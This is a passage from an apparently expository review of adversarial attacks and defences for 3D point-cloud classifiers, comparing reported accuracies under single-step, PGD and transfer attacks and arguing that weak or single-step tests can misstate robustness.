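| CurveNet | 84.72% | 83.43% | 63.90% | 76.22% |
| PointMLP | 77.11% | 69.00% | 10.78% | 45.42% |

After a single sign step, the filter lowered accuracy for four of the five networks. A sign step creates few outliers, so the filter has little to repair and discards useful points instead. Under PGD, however, the filter raised accuracy by 12 to 42 percentage points.

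The second result may overstate the filter's protection, because the filter is described only as a step before classification, not as part of the attacks. If the gradients came from the bare networks, part of the gain may reflect perturbations that no longer fit the cloud once some points are missing. What happened to DUP-Net suggests that much of the gain could disappear if the attacks took the filter into account.

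### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Alonso and colleagues' defence, MAPR, gives the network extra features for each point, such as an estimate of the local curvature, and penalises the network when a small rotation and random jitter change its predictions. It does not train on attacked clouds. Alonso and colleagues compared MAPR with adversarial training on 20-step PGD with a Euclidean limit.

| Network | Sign step, adversarial training | Sign step, MAPR | 20-step PGD, adversarial training | 20-step PGD, MAPR |
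|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 70.38% | 70.95% | 21.56% | 32.82% |
| PointNet++ | 78.44% | 81.08% | 19.49% | 61.79% |
| DGCNN | 84.68% | 81.32% | 42.63% | 50.20% |
| CurveNet | 86.99% | 85.98% | 75.61% | 69.45% |
| PointMLP | 83.95% | 82.25% | 32.78% | 55.83% |

For DGCNN and PointMLP, adversarial training gives higher accuracy than MAPR after a sign step, but lower accuracy under PGD. Accuracy differs between the defences by at most 3.4 points after a sign step and by up to 42 points under PGD. A single-step test can therefore miss a real improvement as well as show a false one. For example, MAPR raised DGCNN's accuracy over the undefended network by less than half a point after a sign step, but by 43 points under PGD.

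The accuracies reported for MAPR under PGD are probably too high as well. Alonso and colleagues ran a transfer attack, which follows the averaged gradients of several other networks, and it lowered the accuracy of all five MAPR networks more than PGD did. PointNet++, for example, kept 47.53% accuracy under the transfer attack and 61.79% under PGD. As with the black-box attacks on max and median pooling, a direct attack should lower accuracy at least as much as one that relies on other networks. The paper doesn't state the budget of either attack, so a larger budget for the transfer attack could also explain the difference.

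A repeated attack that is too weak can be as uninformative as a single step. *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defends a model that matches point clouds to text descriptions of the classes. The defense leaves the model fixed and trains prompts, which are short lists of extra numbers that the model processes along with the cloud and the class names. Three other models, one each for images, text and point clouds, guide the training.

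The undefended model classified 70.99% of clean ModelNet40 clouds correctly and 63.82% after PGD, so PGD succeeded on only about a tenth of the clouds the model had classified correctly. Perturb, the optimised attack by Xiang and colleagues, reduced its accuracy to 0.00%. The model is therefore not robust, and its accuracy after PGD mainly reflects the weakness of that attack.

Gu and colleagues report that PGD, run directly against PointNet++, lowered its accuracy only from 92.06% to 89.79%. A single sign step lowered it to 73.46% in the test by Alonso and colleagues. Gu and colleagues give no budget for PGD and refer instead to the default settings of the public code for IF-Defense, an earlier defence. These results also suggest that the budget was very small, or that the steps were too short to use it, but they can't show which.

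The defended model's 89.14% accuracy under PGD is therefore weak evidence of robustness, especially because Gu and colleagues trained it on both clean and PGD-attacked clouds. Its accuracies of 80.79% under Perturb and 39.99% under AdvPC, an attack designed to transfer between networks, are more informative. Adversarial training gave 68.15% and 32.62% under the same two attacks.

Even those comparisons need care, because the undefended model is a poor baseline. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but here it raised it from 70.99% to 89.95%. Most of that gain presumably came from fitting the model to ModelNet40 at all. Comparing the defended model with one whose prompts were trained only on clean clouds would show how much the attacked clouds added.

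Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *3D-ANC*, replace the classifier's last layer with one direction per class, spaced as far apart in angle as possible, and train the network to align each cloud's features with the direction of its class. On ModelNet40, this raised accuracy under the repeated gradient attack IFGM from 1.6% to 80.2% for PointNet and from 0.0% to 84.3% for DGCNN.

Such large gains without any attacked clouds in training should be checked with an attack that takes the new layer into account, because changing the last layer and the loss also changes the gradient that the attack follows. The main results, which cover nine existing attacks, hint that the defence may have made the gradient less useful to IFGM in particular. On the undefended PointNet, IFGM did more damage than a shape-invariant attack, which tries to preserve the object's surface (1.6% accuracy compared with 18.7%),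 but on the defended one it did much less (80.2% compared with 53.0%). Whatever the cause, 53.0% is a better estimate of the defended network's robustness than 80.2%, and it is still far above the undefended network's 18.7% under the same attack.

Huang, Li and colleagues also tested adversarial training, for which they cite Liu and colleagues. It raised PointNet's accuracy under IFGM from 1.6% to 15.1%, but lowered its average accuracy over the five attacks in the main table from 39.5% to 25.3%. Under KNN, an attack that penalises isolated points, accuracy fell from 30.2% to 4.8%. If Huang, Li and colleagues followed the original single-step recipe, these results are further evidence that single-step adversarial training protects against little beyond the attack used in training.

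Alonso and colleagues still reported a single-step test in 2026, alongside seven other attacks. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Huang, Li and colleagues list a single-step gradient attack in their main comparisons, and Jung and colleagues ran their gradient attacks for 100 steps in *APC*. Four papers are too few to show how common the single-step test is today, but none of them relies on it alone, whereas Zhang, Liang and colleagues did in 2020.
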